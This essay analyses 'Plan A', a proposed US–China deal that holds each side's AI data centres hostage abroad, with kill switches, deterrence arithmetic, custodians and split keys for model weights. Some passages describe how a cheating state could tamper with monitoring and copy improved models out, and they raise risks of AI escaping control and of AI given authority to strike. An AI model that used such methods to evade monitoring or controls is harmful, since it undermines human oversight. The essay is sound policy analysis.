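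Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada and depends on American messages. If either state breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centres. The data centres are abroad because bombing a building in Mongolia should be less likely to start a world war than bombing one in Texas. The plan also confines each state's chip factories and robots to zones that its rival can easily destroy, because otherwise a state that broke the deal could quickly rebuild.

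Each country keeps a reserve, out of its rival's reach, that matches the computing power it had before the deal. If the deal collapses, the reserve is meant to return both sides roughly to where they started. The AI Futures Project expects compute to grow about fivefold a year at first, so about 80 per cent of it would be hostage after one year and 96 per cent after two. The hostage compute would also grow with the AI economy, whereas the fixed deposit that Patell and Guest worried about could come to look trivial to a state that AI had made far richer.

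### Would both governments sign?

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China might agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States would agree because it feared losing control of AI but did not dare to slow down alone.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that one deal could satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Washington is likely to reject Plan A because it gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

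China may also not believe it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted on LessWrong, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. That is fair, but the deal would still have to win over whichever side was ahead.

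According to Friedman, the authors individually gave the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 per cent for the plan or something like it. Friedman also reports that in the authors' analysis, the chance that the plan would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years was about 48 per cent, so the states would need the arrangements for handling a collapse to work.

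### A race between the cheat and the holder

A cheat can defeat a remote destruct button by cutting the cable that carries the command. But if the chips need a fresh "continue" message every day, signed with a private key that only China holds, cutting the cable stops them. China can also stop them by withholding the message. If American soldiers captured the building, China could do this and the chips would switch off the next day.

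This assumes that the chips' shut-off still works. Forethought warns that a cheating party could have secretly disabled it beforehand, so the plan also needs bombs.

China could also abuse its control of the messages. Mongolia borders China, so Chinese troops could seize the American data centres there, and China could then sign its own messages and use the chips. To prevent this, the chips could require a second message from the United States, much as the Thor missiles in Britain needed two keys. A captor would then have billions of dollars' worth of hardware that it could not run, so the chips would be like Williamson's ugly daughter, a hostage the captor has little reason to keep.

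Even a perfect switch is useless if the holder acts too late. Suppose that the United States starts a secret intelligence explosion in Mongolia and China responds as follows (the times are invented):

| Step | Time it takes | Time since the cheating began |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment flags work that nobody can explain | 3 days | 3 days |
| Chinese experts rule out a faulty sensor | 2 days | 5 days |
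| China's leaders decide to act | 2 days | 7 days |
| The last "continue" message runs out | 1 day | 8 days |

In 2033, the explosion takes about 15 days and China stops it roughly halfway through, but in 2040 it finishes on the first day, before the equipment has flagged anything.

Even halfway through the explosion, it may be too late to stop a cheat. Forethought describes how a cheating state could tamper with the monitoring, start the explosion and copy the improved models to safety as they appeared. It would also get ready to defend its own data centres and to attack its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. If China destroyed the American chips on the eighth day, the United States would still have a week's worth of new models and ideas, and a head start in rebuilding. Troops flown in on the sixth day could protect any chips that no longer responded to the switch.

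Forethought suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country altogether. It also suggests having all AI systems refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, though engineers need that kind of help to strengthen it.

The states could also shorten the last step by making each message valid for an hour, but then an hour-long cable or software fault would shut down most of a country's AI. It may be better to use the switch to stop the chips on suspicion, before anyone is certain. China could withhold messages on the third day, when the equipment first flagged the work, and resume them if the experts found a faulty sensor. The United States would have lost two days of computing, whereas bombing a data centre by mistake could not be undone. But a holder allowed to stop the chips on suspicion could do so whenever it wanted a favour, so the agreement would have to limit the number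 or length of such pauses.

### Whether the holder would go through with it

The threats in Plan A work differently from those in nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States from launching its missiles at Russia. In data centres, the same fear would keep China from destroying American chips, since the United States would then destroy China's. Forethought points out that this is the opposite of what the plan needs, because it would discourage China from punishing the Americans for cheating.

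China would have to choose between losing both sides' new computing power and racing with its own intact. Under the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but the reserves are split 80 to 8 in America's favour. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China's computing power from a little over half of America's to a tenth. It would also destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

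China would still have a reason to carry out its threat to destroy the chips and factories if it thought that a race could end with AI escaping everyone's control. Suppose that China's loss would be 1,000 if AI escaped control, 100 if America dominated, and 200 if China destroyed the chips and factories, which would end the danger. If China expected to lose the race, it would carry out the threat only if it put the chance of losing control at more than 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, its expected loss from racing is 145, so it would race. The Americans could therefore cheat safely if they believed that the Chinese government put the chance that low. China could likewise cheat safely if it believed that a new American president thought the danger exaggerated.

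Corporate lobbying seems to me the most serious objection to the plan, because better equipment would not solve it. As Forethought notes, Nvidia lobbied the American government into removing export controls on its chips, and companies would fight far harder to stop their government from wiping out most of the economy.

Its suggested fix is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a breach, without waiting for a human decision. That would save two days in the timed example and make the threat believable. But it would also bring back the problem of finding an AI that both sides trust with weapons, and it would make false alarms far more dangerous. If each side's system checked once an hour and wrongly reported a breach once in a million checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 16 per cent.

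Forethought would rather start with fewer chips held hostage. The states could stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software, so that a collapse would do less harm and nobody would have to threaten most of the economy. They could still add chips later, but governments would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. This approach has two drawbacks. Algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and larger models whose written reasoning people can read may be safer than small, efficient models that reason in a form nobody can follow.

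In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, a staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum, also favoured restricting chips and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A's main advantage over these alternatives is that it gives people more of what they want from AI during the slowdown, which might make the deal easier to win support for.

### Disputes, false alarms and first strikes

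A nuclear power can watch for missiles on radar. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the warning a state would get about AI to a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, announcing that someone may have launched. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) had raised a similar difficulty with proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

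The plan's own story includes a hard case in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because nobody can check the safety of a model that picks up new abilities later. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

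*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments normally sign agreements to avoid this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger party does not simply get its way. Under Plan A, each government could cripple the other's economy, and they would have no procedure for settling a dispute before one of them did. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better scheme, and still considered the plan a "significant improvement over the status quo." The plan may be an improvement in dealing with the dangers from AI, but the lack of a dispute procedure gives both governments a reason not to sign. A tribunal like the one Maas and Olasunkanmi propose for treaty-following agents could fill part of that gap.

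Unequal stakes make this worse. If the exchanged chips are worth 80 to the United States and 30 to China, because China's economy depends less on them, China could lose 30 to inflict a loss of 80. If China cared enough about its relative position, it might then provoke a collapse on purpose. The reserves would discourage this, since a collapse would leave the United States with ten times China's computing power. Negotiators could try to balance the hostages, perhaps by having China pledge factories as well as chips. But each side would exaggerate the value of what it had handed over, and the balance would shift every year.

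Friedman also worries that vulnerable data centres invite a first strike. Nuclear submarines make deterrence more stable because they survive an attack and can retaliate. A data centre built to be easy to destroy would not survive, so a government that expected an attack would be under pressure to act before losing the data centre.

Striking first is still not worthwhile if the victim can reliably retaliate. China could destroy the chips in Mongolia, but the American switch and the American missiles aimed at Canada would be unharmed. The danger is that a state could secretly make its own chips immune and then strike without losing anything. Inspectors would therefore need to test the switches regularly by letting messages lapse at a few randomly chosen sites and confirming that the chips stop.

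### Third countries as custodians

Friedman complains that Plan A treats Mongolia and Canada merely as convenient locations, although both would bargain over money, security and access to the technology. They would also have to agree to let foreign powers bomb their territory. Canada is an American ally, so Beijing might suspect it of helping Washington to seize the Chinese chips.

Patell and Guest propose a more modest version, in which the United States would keep some of its chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it tried to dominate a rival. A signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which hardly matters for training a model or having it write a report. The delay could matter in missile defence, so the armed forces would want to keep their chips, the ones a rival fears most, at home.

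A neutral custodian such as Singapore would have less reason than China to invent a breach, but also less reason to punish a real one. If the United States really had become overwhelmingly powerful, punishing it would mean angering it for China's sake. "Continue" messages would help only a little, because Washington could threaten Singapore into sending them.

The exchange is also more complicated with more than two AI powers. Forethought considers the case in which Europe catches up. If some European data centres are within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country can stop Europe alone. The United States would depend on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and could not prevent China and Europe from cheating together.

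### Splitting the key to a model

States can rely less on a single custodian by dividing the power among several, so that any two out of three can act. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret number in this way. The same method could protect a model's weights, so that no state could run the model alone.

Suppose the weights are encrypted with the key 42. (Real keys are far longer.) Someone draws a straight line that starts at 42 and rises at each step by a randomly chosen amount, here 17. The United States receives the line's height after one step, 59. China receives the height after two steps, 76, and Switzerland the height after three, 93.

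Any two of them can find the key. China and Switzerland see that the line rises by 17 between their points, so they subtract 17 twice from 76 to get the key, 42. One number alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through 59 can start anywhere. The real method uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no hint of the key.

The third share prevents a deadlock. If there were only two shares and both were needed, either state could lock the model for good by refusing to cooperate or by losing its share. With three, either the United States or China can run the model if Switzerland agrees. But the two could then compete for Switzerland's favour, and the loser would have no veto.

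Splitting the key also changes who can steal it. Suppose that a spy has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing any one custodian's share, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance that an outsider gets the key | Chance that one of the rivals gets it by theft |
|---|---|---|
| Two shares, both necessary | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Three shares, any two sufficient | 2.8 per cent | 19 per cent |

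A rival already holds one share, so it needs only one more, and the third custodian gives it a second possible source. The custodians could replace their shares every month with new ones for the same key. A thief would then have to combine two shares from the same month, which makes slow espionage much less useful. Replacing the shares does little against a rival, because its own share is always up to date.

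The harder problem comes when the custodians use the key. Whoever combines the shares can unlock the weights and copy them, and then no longer needs permission to use them. The custodians would therefore have to combine the shares inside a sealed chip that ran the model without revealing the key, and both sides would have to trust that chip.

The states could avoid bringing the pieces together by dividing the model itself. Language models process text in a series of layers and produce it a word or part of a word at a time. If the first half of the layers ran in America and the second half in China, 10,000 kilometres away, producing each word would require a round trip across the ocean. That would limit each conversation to about ten words a second, which is still faster than most people read, and the data centres could handle many conversations at once. Either side could stop the model by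 withdrawing its half. But a state could try to train a replacement for the other half, which would probably take less computing power than training a whole new model.

Joint custody does not work for a model that one state has already trained, because that state could keep a secret copy. A rival can count the chips that arrive in Mongolia and be confident that they are no longer in Texas, but it cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file. The states would have to train the model under joint control from the beginning and never let the complete weights exist outside that control.

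### What governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing are far from exchanging hostages. They agreed on a dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, but neither government has handed over anything under it that it would lose by breaking its word.

A working incident channel would still be useful for joint custody. In the timed example, China spends two days finding out whether its equipment is faulty, and a quick, honest answer from Washington could settle this in an hour. If Washington were cheating, it would use the same channel to stall, so China would need to stick to its own deadline whatever the Americans told it.

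IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and prepare ways to verify them. Friedman also favours starting small, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side can reverse. He would also require notice before a state withdraws and have a third party settle disputes.

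The two governments could test joint custody with a small number of chips. Each might place a few thousand new chips in a third country, give the other a switch, and spend a year finding out how often messages failed and how long it took to explain a false alarm. They would learn a good deal about the equipment, but not whether either government would destroy most of its own economy to punish a breach, because so little would be at stake in the trial.
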